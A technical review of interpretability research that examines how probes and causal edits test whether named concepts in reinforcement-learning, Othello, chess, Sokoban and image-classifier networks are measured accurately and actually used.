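Predicted penalty is the hardest alternative to rule out. It is the expected total of the robot's costs from now on, E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], where cₜ is the cost t steps ahead and γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. Many methods for training safe agents fit an estimate of this total, so the network may well contain one, and it will usually be high when a hazard is close. But a robot half a metre from a hazard is likely to incur a cost if it is driving towards it and little or none if it is backing away. If switching from driving forwards to backing away changes f as much as doubling the distance does, "predicted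 penalty" is at least as good a name for f as "distance to a hazard".

The colour test applies only to robots that use a camera, because the standard version of the task supplies a simulated range reading for each kind of object. It is a demanding test for agents that learn from images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues took agents trained only on the original Atari games and tested them on versions modified by editing the game's memory. In Boxing, turning the player's own figure red cut the score of an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, from 99 to −1. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red cut the score from 391 to 4, although turning all the bricks red did no harm. The PPO agents received greyscale images, so the new colours may have changed how clearly the objects stood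 out from the background. A distance feature could fail in the same way on a hazard of an unfamiliar colour.

To test whether the robot uses f, the researcher edits it, preferably when the goal is directly behind a hazard. Setting f to a value typical of a distant hazard should make the robot drive straight on, while a random change of the same size should not. Probes for speed and goal distance should give about the same readings before and after the edit. Lowering a feature that represents predicted penalty would also make the robot drive straight on, so this test cannot rule out that f represents predicted penalty rather than distance.

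### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for Pong and eight other Atari games that base every decision on named quantities. Each agent receives a list of objects and their positions, read from the game's memory. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree that people can read. Delfosse and colleagues call the result a successive concept bottleneck agent.

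A formula computes each of these distances from true coordinates, so there is no need to test whether their names are accurate. The distances also cannot carry hidden extra information, as learned concepts in image models can. But an accurately named distance may not be one the agent relies on. In the Pong decision that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed largely to ignore the ball, so it would have been wrong to explain the move by the distance to the ball.

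The agent could play this way because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) reported 0.84 from ten random games. A correlation of 0.84 means the two heights share 71 per cent of their variance, so they would often differ in ordinary play. At 0.996 they share 99 per cent, and a feature that followed the opponent perfectly would look like an almost perfect measure of the ball. The opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

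*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had suggested this shortcut before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. The 2021 paper compared agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball with agents trained against one that moved at random whenever the ball was travelling away from it. It proposed that the first group used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

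Delfosse and colleagues tested their reading of the tree by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. In the original game, the concept agents had scored 17.2 and ordinary networks that learned from the screen had scored 16.4, where a score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. With the opponent hidden, both fell to the level of random play, which scores about −20.7 in the original game. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had picked out the ball and both paddles, but they could not show whether the network treated the opponent's paddle as an opponent or as a substitute for the ball.

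Hiding the opponent also creates a scene unlike any in training, which might be enough to disrupt an agent's play. A fairer test keeps the opponent in view but breaks the link between its position and the ball's. Blüml and colleagues, from the same research group, used a "lazy" opponent that stays still while the ball is moving towards the agent, which should make the game no harder. They tested six agents that had learned from the screen, listed here by training algorithm.

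| Agent | Original Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Performance collapsed in five of the six agents. IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error, so it probably relied much more on the ball than the others did, and the shortcut is not an inevitable result of learning Pong from the screen. Blüml and colleagues also asked people to practise 15 original games and then play a modified version of each. Average human scores fell in only two of the games, neither of them Pong.

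The concept agents were easy to repair. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which scored 17.5 and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Removing only the distance between the paddles might not have worked with a neural policy, because a network that still has both positions can compute the distance from them. In eight of the nine games, removing all the named relations made no significant difference to the neural agent.

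No independent group seems to have repeated the Pong tests. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) tested PPO agents on rebuilt versions of 15 Atari games, including Pong, and again found that most modifications lowered scores. They caution that some modifications change a game's objective or best strategy, so a lower score in those cases does not show that the agent relied on a shortcut.

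### Matching neurons to formulas in lunar lander and blackjack

Most networks have no named quantities built in, so researchers must match names to neurons afterwards. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) did this for agents that play blackjack and land a simulated spacecraft. They defined a concept as a yes-or-no statement about the state. For the lander, most of the basic ("atomic") concepts are intervals, such as a horizontal position between −0.25 and 0. For blackjack, they are the player's possible totals, the dealer's possible cards, and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. A search then joins these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" into formulas of up to five parts.

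Jiang and colleagues recorded each neuron in 10,000 states and counted it as on when its activation was above zero. If A is the set of states in which the neuron is on and C is the set in which a formula is true, the Jaccard score is

J = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The formula with the highest score becomes the neuron's label. In the blackjack network, neuron 28 matched "the player's total is 17 to 21" with a score of 0.92, and neuron 17 matched "the dealer shows 7 to 10" with 0.89. The weakest match among the five examples, a formula about strong hands, scored 0.60.

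A high score means less when the formula is usually true. Neuron 6 also scored 0.89, for the formula "the player's total is not 9, 10 or 11". In Gymnasium's version of blackjack, 148 of the 169 equally likely pairs of opening cards, or about 88 per cent, satisfy this formula. A neuron that was on for every opening hand would score 0.88 without responding to the cards. More generally, if a neuron is on in a share p of states and an unrelated formula is true in a share q, the expected score is about pq / (p + q − pq). Reporting this baseline beside each score would show how far the score exceeds chance.

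Jiang and colleagues tested some of the labels by editing the state. When the player had a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 had an activation of 2.04 and the network chose to stick (take no more cards). When they changed the total to 14, the activation fell to −1.03 and the network chose to take another card. Each unit of activation adds 0.37 to the value of sticking and 0.16 to the value of taking a card, so there is also some evidence that the network uses the neuron in making this choice.

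But neuron 28 might measure how much better it is to stick than to take a card, which also falls when the total drops from 20 to 14. Another of Jiang and colleagues' edits could distinguish between the two labels. When the player's total was 15, changing the dealer's card from 9 to 5 made the network switch from taking a card to sticking. This change should make neuron 28 more active if it measures the advantage of sticking, but should not affect it if it measures the player's total. They report the activation of neuron 17 for this pair of hands, but not that of neuron 28.

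The lander example has a similar problem. The formula for neuron 5 is true if the craft's angle is between 0.15 and 1. It is also true if three conditions hold together:

- the horizontal position x is not between −0.25 and 0;
- the angle is not between −1 and −0.15;
- either the horizontal velocity is between −0.4 and 0.2, or x is between 0.25 and 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues tested a state in which the craft was at x = 0.27, to the right of the landing pad, and was drifting left at 0.13. The neuron's activation was 4.00, and the network fired the left engine. When they changed x to −0.24 and left the other variables alone, the activation fell to −4.48 and the network fired the main engine instead.

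This fits the formula, but it fits simpler labels equally well. The edit moved the craft from the right of the pad to the left, so the neuron might measure "right of the pad". The craft's leftward drift had been carrying it towards the pad and now carried it away, so the neuron might instead measure "approaching the pad". Changing one state variable had changed at least three things the neuron might measure. Two more edits, with the angle unchanged, would separate them.

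| Edited state | Neuron 5's formula | "Right of the pad" | "Approaching the pad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −0.50, drifting left at 0.13 | On | Off | Off |
| x = −0.24, drifting right at 0.13 | Off | Off | On |

The edit does not establish use either, because x affects many neurons besides neuron 5, and any of them could have caused the switch of engine. Setting neuron 5 to −4.48 while leaving the craft at x = 0.27 would test neuron 5's contribution.

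Jiang and colleagues describe four edits, each in a single state. They do not report the second-best formulas' scores, or how well the winning formulas fit states outside the search. The search compares hundreds of formulas for each neuron, so some probably score almost as well as the winner, and the winning score is probably somewhat inflated.

### Choosing concepts and overriding them

Researchers chose the candidate concepts by hand in the lander and blackjack study, and choosing well takes time and expertise. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice for agents that act only on named yes-or-no concepts. Their principle is that a concept is relevant if the agent would otherwise confuse states that call for different actions. They measure the difference between two states s and s′ as

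D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that a trained agent can expect after taking action a in state s. From a large set of candidates, their method picks a fixed number of concepts so that states with the same concept values differ as little as possible on this measure.

Raman and colleagues compared the method with random choice and two simpler rules, selecting a quarter of the candidates in each of five environments. When the agents received the true concept values, the method did best in four environments but poorly in Pong. In cart-pole, its reward was 159 per cent higher than with the next-best rule. The method did well in Pong when a network had to predict the concepts from images.

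Relevance to a decision is closer to the use claim than to the measurement claim. The 228 candidate concepts for Pong include statements about both the opponent's paddle and the ball. If the paddle and the ball move together, a statement about the opponent's height will separate states almost as well as one about the ball's height. The method takes its states from a trained agent's play, so it may have little basis for selecting the statement about the ball.

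Replacing predicted concepts with their true values provides better evidence about whether the concepts' names are accurate. In cart-pole, some of the networks that predicted concepts were only about 85 per cent accurate. Replacing half of the predicted concepts with their true values raised the reward by 7 per cent, and replacing three quarters raised it by 30 per cent. True values would be unlikely to help unless the policy used the concepts roughly as their names imply. However, the policy receives the predictors' unrounded scores, which may carry information beyond the named concept.

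Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, replaced concepts with alternatives instead of true values, using agents that played Go on a 7-by-7 board. Pravetz sorted positions into 64 clusters according to a trained network's activations, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a new policy that received only the cluster's number. In each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the assigned cluster with each of five others. The chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of these 2,500 interventions.

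This shows that the move depends on the cluster, which is expected because the policy has no other information about the board. The figure mainly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves, and clusters that meant nothing to a Go player could produce the same result. Winning games is not strong evidence of meaningful clusters either, because one of Pravetz's agents assigned every position it met to a single cluster and still won 98 per cent of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

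The 69.4 per cent also cannot support a label, because the clusters have numbers instead of names. When Pravetz replaced the policy's moves in cluster 16 with random legal ones, the win rate fell from 100 to 51.8 per cent. This shows that the cluster matters, but it would not show that a label such as "defending a weak group" was correct, because the win rate would fall by the same amount whatever the cluster was called.

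A cluster would also need to be stable for a name to fit it. Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the same positions always end up together and about 0 if they do so only by chance. The index was 0.214. Pravetz attributes the low value partly to the arbitrary numbering of clusters, but the index ignores numbering, so the groupings must have changed considerably. Another measure of shared structure was higher, at 0.587, which suggests that the groupings still had a good deal in common. Even so, a name that suits a cluster in one run may not suit any cluster in the next.

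The policy's design also counts against a name like "defending a weak group". The policy receives only the cluster's number, so it ranks the 50 possible actions in the same order for every position in the cluster, and its choice varies only with which moves are legal. Weak groups appear in different parts of the board, and a fixed ranking cannot adjust to their location. "Positions in which to play at this point" would describe the cluster's role more accurately.

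## Board positions, chess knowledge and plans in game-playing networks

A label can also fail because the researcher chose slightly the wrong concept. A probe for that concept can do badly if the network instead has a feature for a closely related one. This mistake is easier to find in board games, because a program can compute the value of almost any concept a researcher defines.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

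In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model learned to predict the next square without seeing a board or the rules. Its most probable move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent for a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

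Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, misclassifying 20.4 per cent of squares even at the best layer, compared with 26.7 per cent for probes of an untrained network. Much of this accuracy did not require distinguishing black from white. An average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty over a full game, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would misclassify about 26.6 per cent. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

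A nonlinear probe can do calculations of its own, however, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the probe, not the model, computed the board. Li and colleagues partly checked this with an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. A probe that could work out the board from the moves by itself should do well on those activations, but the nonlinear probes misclassified 25.4 per cent of squares, hardly better than the linear ones.

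In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Labels | Probe | Highest accuracy at any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7 |
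| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

The network's activations contained the information about colour, but the construct was wrongly specified. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then c = mp, where 1 means black. Since m² = 1, m × c = p, which averages zero if the two players move equally often. A linear probe for "black" therefore gains almost nothing from a feature that tracks m perfectly. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p, so it probably did compute part of the answer itself, though only the easy step of converting ownership into colour.

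The pole's falls and recoveries obscured a relationship in a similar way. A researcher who had thought only in terms of black and white could still have found the problem by training one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Both probes should succeed, and their directions should have opposite signs.

*How High Is 0.6?* suggests a way to put such scores on a common scale. The floor is the score that simple information already allows, the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the measure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

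(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello the list of moves determines the board, so a probe could in principle reach 100 per cent accuracy. A baseline that recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of each disc at random scores 73.4 per cent. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closes more than 98 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. The linear "black" and "white" probe closes 6 per cent of it by Nanda and colleagues' measurement and 23 per cent by Li and colleagues'. The "black" and "white" probe's small gain may come from information about whose turn it is, since the player who has just moved tends to own more discs. A stricter baseline would also use the colour each disc had when it was played.

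### Editing the board

To test whether OthelloGPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed one chosen disc as flipped. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The model made 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have seen those boards in training, so it is hard to explain the result by memorization.

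Nanda and colleagues obtained the same effect by adding the linear probe's direction to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

The earlier edits succeeded even though they used the labels "black" and "white". Within a single position, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" (or the reverse), so a successful edit fits both pairs of labels equally well. The pairs can be distinguished only by comparing positions across turns, because the same "mine" direction should produce a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's. Nanda and colleagues used one set of directions for all their test positions, which presumably included both players' turns, so their results favour "mine" and "yours".

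They also found that the board does not explain all of the model's moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recovered the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. At that stage, the model seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, including using the board.

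Later studies have mostly supported the player-relative board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that it appears even in a model with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reported that seven language models learned the board layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on more than one version of the rules. A probe's directions for the classic rules could edit boards under a variant with comparable accuracy, although the directions for the two rule sets were only moderately similar. Low similarity between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things.

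The clearest negative result comes from a version of OthelloGPT trained on about 112,000 championship games. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares in this model, far fewer than in an untrained one. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues in which the championship model accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones led to mostly invalid games. A board position should have the same legal continuations however the players reached it, and a probe's accuracy does not test whether the model follows this rule.

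Cao and colleagues looked for signs of illegal moves in the model trained on random games. Their detector compares how much the activations change from step to step before and after a given move. It gave a randomly chosen illegal move a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. Using features from one type of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75 per cent. Because every training game was legal, an illegal move is also an unfamiliar input. The detector might respond to anything unfamiliar, so it has not yet been shown to measure illegality specifically.

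### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess players use many concepts that are defined less exactly than the colour of a disc. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but they studied only the network, which outputs a probability for each move and a value v, the expected result of the game.

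McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took some of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores a position by adding up components such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. They computed each concept for positions from human games and trained a probe for it at each of the network's 20 layers, at many stages of the network's training.

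For a concept with values c and a layer with activations z, the probe's weights w and constant b minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|.

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Without this term, a probe could fit accidental patterns in its roughly 100,000 training positions, because each layer has 16,384 activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a similar probe outputs a probability. McGrath and colleagues tested the probes on 30,000 other positions. They scored numerical concepts by the share of variance explained (R²) and yes-or-no concepts by accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

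Three controls accompany these scores. A probe of the network's input shows what information is available before the network computes anything. A probe of the untrained network shows what score random mixing of the input can produce. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

The input control is needed for simple concepts. In a 2021 preprint of the same study, McGrath and colleagues report that a probe can predict the number of pieces a player has from any layer and from the input itself, so a high score for that concept is no evidence of what the network has learned. But the control can also lead researchers to overestimate what a network has learned. The difference between the two players' piece counts is a simple sum over the input, yet probes could predict it only after training, because the penalty on their weights kept them from using enough of the board. A layer may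 therefore score higher than the input only because it stores the same information more compactly.

For many concepts, probe scores were low before training and rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps, while for a few others they stayed near zero. After 64,000 steps, probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an R² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. They also did well at predicting whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move. They did less well on Stockfish's overall measure of threats and poorly on several pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of a bishop's colour.

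A network may represent a concept even when the probe score is low. Pawns are numerous and spread across the board, so the penalty on the probe's weights may affect them more than other pieces. Stockfish's threat score depends on both which threats exist and how much weight Stockfish gives each one, and AlphaZero may weight the same threats differently. In fully trained networks, the probe scores for threats and for "imbalance" (another part of Stockfish's assessment of material) peaked at early layers and then dropped. Later layers may discard these quantities after using them, or encode them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

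### What a probe for Stockfish's score measures

McGrath and colleagues examined the test positions on which the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 of these positions where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore captures that are about to happen, because Stockfish's search will deal with them. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange of pieces, so its network has to account for the next capture.

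The probe's largest errors thus came partly from differences in what the two chess programs include in a position's score. The name "Stockfish's total score" does not fit well in those positions. "AlphaZero's expected result" may be better, since the network was trained to predict results, and both Stockfish's score and the expected result depend on who is winning. A researcher could test the two names by selecting positions in which Stockfish's score and the network's value v differ, and checking which one the probe's output matches more closely.

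McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts themselves to predict v, with the formula

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b),

where c lists the concept values and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the values that chess books give the pieces. With broader concepts, material gained weight early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained most of theirs after 32,000 steps. This links the concepts to the network's output without using any activations. It shows that AlphaZero's evaluations vary with king safety, for example, but not that the feature found by the king-safety probe affects them.

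The remaining problem, in the preprint's words, is that "we cannot tell if we are getting a confounder or the concept itself". Changing one chess concept alone would help to separate the two, but this is not always possible. Suppose that a queen is under attack but is also shielding its king from check. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so one edit to the board changes at least two concepts. Editing the activations avoids this difficulty but, according to the preprint, may produce a state so unlike normal ones that later layers compute nonsense.

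The scores compare each probe only with the concept it was trained on. Comparing it with all the other concepts would show, for example, whether the "threats" probe correlates more strongly with material or mobility than with threats. This is hard to test with human games because a player with more material often has more mobility and more threats too. Positions chosen so that these advantages vary separately would provide a stronger test.

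Later work on AlphaZero has tried to find concepts without human labels. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse directions v that separate the line of play AlphaZero chose from an inferior line it had considered. In the simplest case they required v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the chosen and inferior lines. They kept directions that helped another AI system learn to play similar positions and that seemed to contain information missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions and became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in related ones.

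This is evidence, though from only four people, that the directions capture something useful and learnable. It does not show that any name given to a concept is accurate, and Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

Research on Leela Chess Zero, another neural chess engine, has added the causal evidence that McGrath and colleagues lacked. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy on a set of puzzles. Activations on that future move's destination square were also unusually important to the network's choice of current move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly between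 positions. A name such as "planned move" may therefore suit a feature only in some positions.

### Probing for plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to solve these levels without any built-in method of predicting the effects of its moves. The network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

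Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts, each with a separate value for every square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each value is up, down, left, right or never.

The labels record what the agent does in the rest of the level, and a probe could predict that without reading a plan. For example, if walls leave only one way to push a box off a square, the probe could predict the direction of the push from the positions of the walls alone.

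To find out how much a probe could predict from the visible level, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw observation, a grid with seven numbers for each square. The network and baseline probes were all linear, and each received the numbers for either a single square or a three-by-three patch. Because most squares have the value "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be highly accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each of the five values, this score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe finds, and it then averages the five results equally.

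Probes of the network's activations scored far higher than the baseline probes for both concepts at every layer. Enlarging the patch improved the baseline probes considerably but the activation probes only slightly, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at that square's position. The gap between the two sets of probes makes it unlikely that the activation probes relied on nearby walls and boxes to predict the agent's route.

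The comparison with the baseline is less good at separating a plan from other information about the level, because the activations for a square can contain information from distant parts of the grid, while the baseline sees at most nine squares. A probe that received the whole observation would be a fairer comparison. Probing the network before training, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero, would also show how much random mixing across squares contributes to the probe's accuracy.

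Other results fit the idea of a plan better. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately with each update, although nothing on the board changed. A feature that merely recorded walls and boxes would not be expected to improve while the agent waited. During training, the probes' scores rose along with the number of extra levels the agent could solve when given this time.

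### Redirecting the agent

The causal test used levels built with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Bush and colleagues added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The choice was between paths for the agent itself in one set of 200 levels and for a box in another. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, with those for random directions of similar size.

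| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance to the short route can make the agent avoid it, and their results varied widely between sets of random directions. The probe directions still did much better, most convincingly for boxes at the third layer. Both routes are open, so the walls alone cannot explain the agent's choice.

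A parallel study tested similar probes under harder conditions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own network of the same type and edited it during difficult standard levels. They also changed the method of editing. Bush and colleagues added a probe's direction w to the activations h, so that h′ = h + w. This raises the probe's score w·h by the same amount, ‖w‖², whatever it was before. Taufeeque and colleagues chose a target score α and made the smallest change that reaches it:

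h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) p/‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's direction. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero, so that the activations would not favour two directions at once. They report that they needed this method to see causal effects on the difficult levels.

The results below are percentages. The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. For the best-case effect on boxes, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box.

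| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to causal effect. The probes for the agent's moves and for the next box scored above 70 per cent, but editing along their directions seldom redirected the agent. The network may compute these quantities from its plan for the boxes but make little further use of them.

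The effect for the agent's moves is far below the 90 per cent or more that Bush and colleagues obtained, but the two tests differ. Bush and colleagues edited many squares, repeated most of the edits at every step, and used levels in which both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, on levels where a different move could be a mistake. They suggest that information about the other squares contradicted the edit, and they observed that the agent usually formed a better plan once the edits stopped. The effect may also be smaller because the plan for the boxes often determines where the agent must walk. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had to choose a path before reaching any box, so its own planned moves could matter more.

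Both studies support the name "plan" for the box directions, but they differ over what counts as "search". Bush and colleagues describe the network as extending possible paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, and abandoning those that do not work. Taufeeque and colleagues say search requires generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one, though they have little confidence in this negative result.

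*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later traced the mechanism in a network of this type. Certain channels, each holding one number per square, represent pushes in particular directions, so a researcher can read the plan from them without training a probe. The network's weights extend these paths from both ends until they reach a target or an obstacle, and competing paths suppress one another until one wins. This confirms the two-way extension that Bush and colleagues described and shows how the network chooses between paths. To call the process "search" in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, a researcher would also have to show that the network chooses a path because of its predicted outcome.

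## Objects in images and concept activation vectors

A program can compute almost any chess concept from a position, but people have to label the photographs that show a horse. Objects in photographs also usually appear with other things, such as horses with grass and toilets with sinks. A probe that separates photographs with horses from those without them may have learned to detect horses, grass or both.

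### Scoring a concept's influence on a class

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector and a score for explaining classifications. To test how stripes affect a network's zebra score s, for example, the user trains a "stripes" vector v against a set of random pictures. For each zebra picture x, with activations h(x), the directional derivative S(x) = ∇s(h(x))·v gives the sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A value near 1 means moving the activations towards stripes almost always raises the zebra score, and a value near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of each effect, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount still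 gets a 1.

Even randomly chosen pictures produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain each vector against different sets of random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one network, this test removed a false result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

The test measures reliability, so it cannot detect a confounder in the concept pictures. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the concept pictures wore suits. Retraining the vector against new random pictures would not remove the suits from the concept pictures, so every version would probably still partly represent suits.

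Kim and colleagues also tested the score on networks whose reliance on each concept they could estimate. They added captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where only a network that relied on the picture should stay accurate. All four relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and the picture concept scored higher than the caption concept. For cucumbers, networks trained with more random captions relied more on the picture, and the picture concept's score was higher too. The score can therefore track use when two concepts are as distinct as an object and a printed word, but concepts such as horses and pastures are harder to separate.

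### A horse probe trained without horses

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested how much a probe depends on whatever appears alongside its concept. The study used ResNet50, a common image classifier, and 148 kinds of object from Broden, a collection of labelled images.

1. They trained an ordinary probe to separate 50 pictures with horses from 50 without.
2. They ran this probe on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one.
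3. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. They tested both probes on the same 100 pictures with horses and 100 without.

The second probe had no horses in its training data, yet false-positive probes like it did almost as well as ordinary ones. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were 81 per cent accurate and the false-positive probes 74 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

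The two vectors for each concept also pointed in similar directions. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44, and those for "countertop" and "toilet", the most similar pair of different concepts, had a similarity of 0.54. On average, a concept's ordinary vector and the one trained without the concept were more similar than the ordinary vectors for any two different concepts.

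The ordinary probe fails on discriminant validity because it agrees closely with the false-positive probe, which measures things other than horses. Accuracy does not test for this because it measures only convergence, the probe's agreement with human labels.

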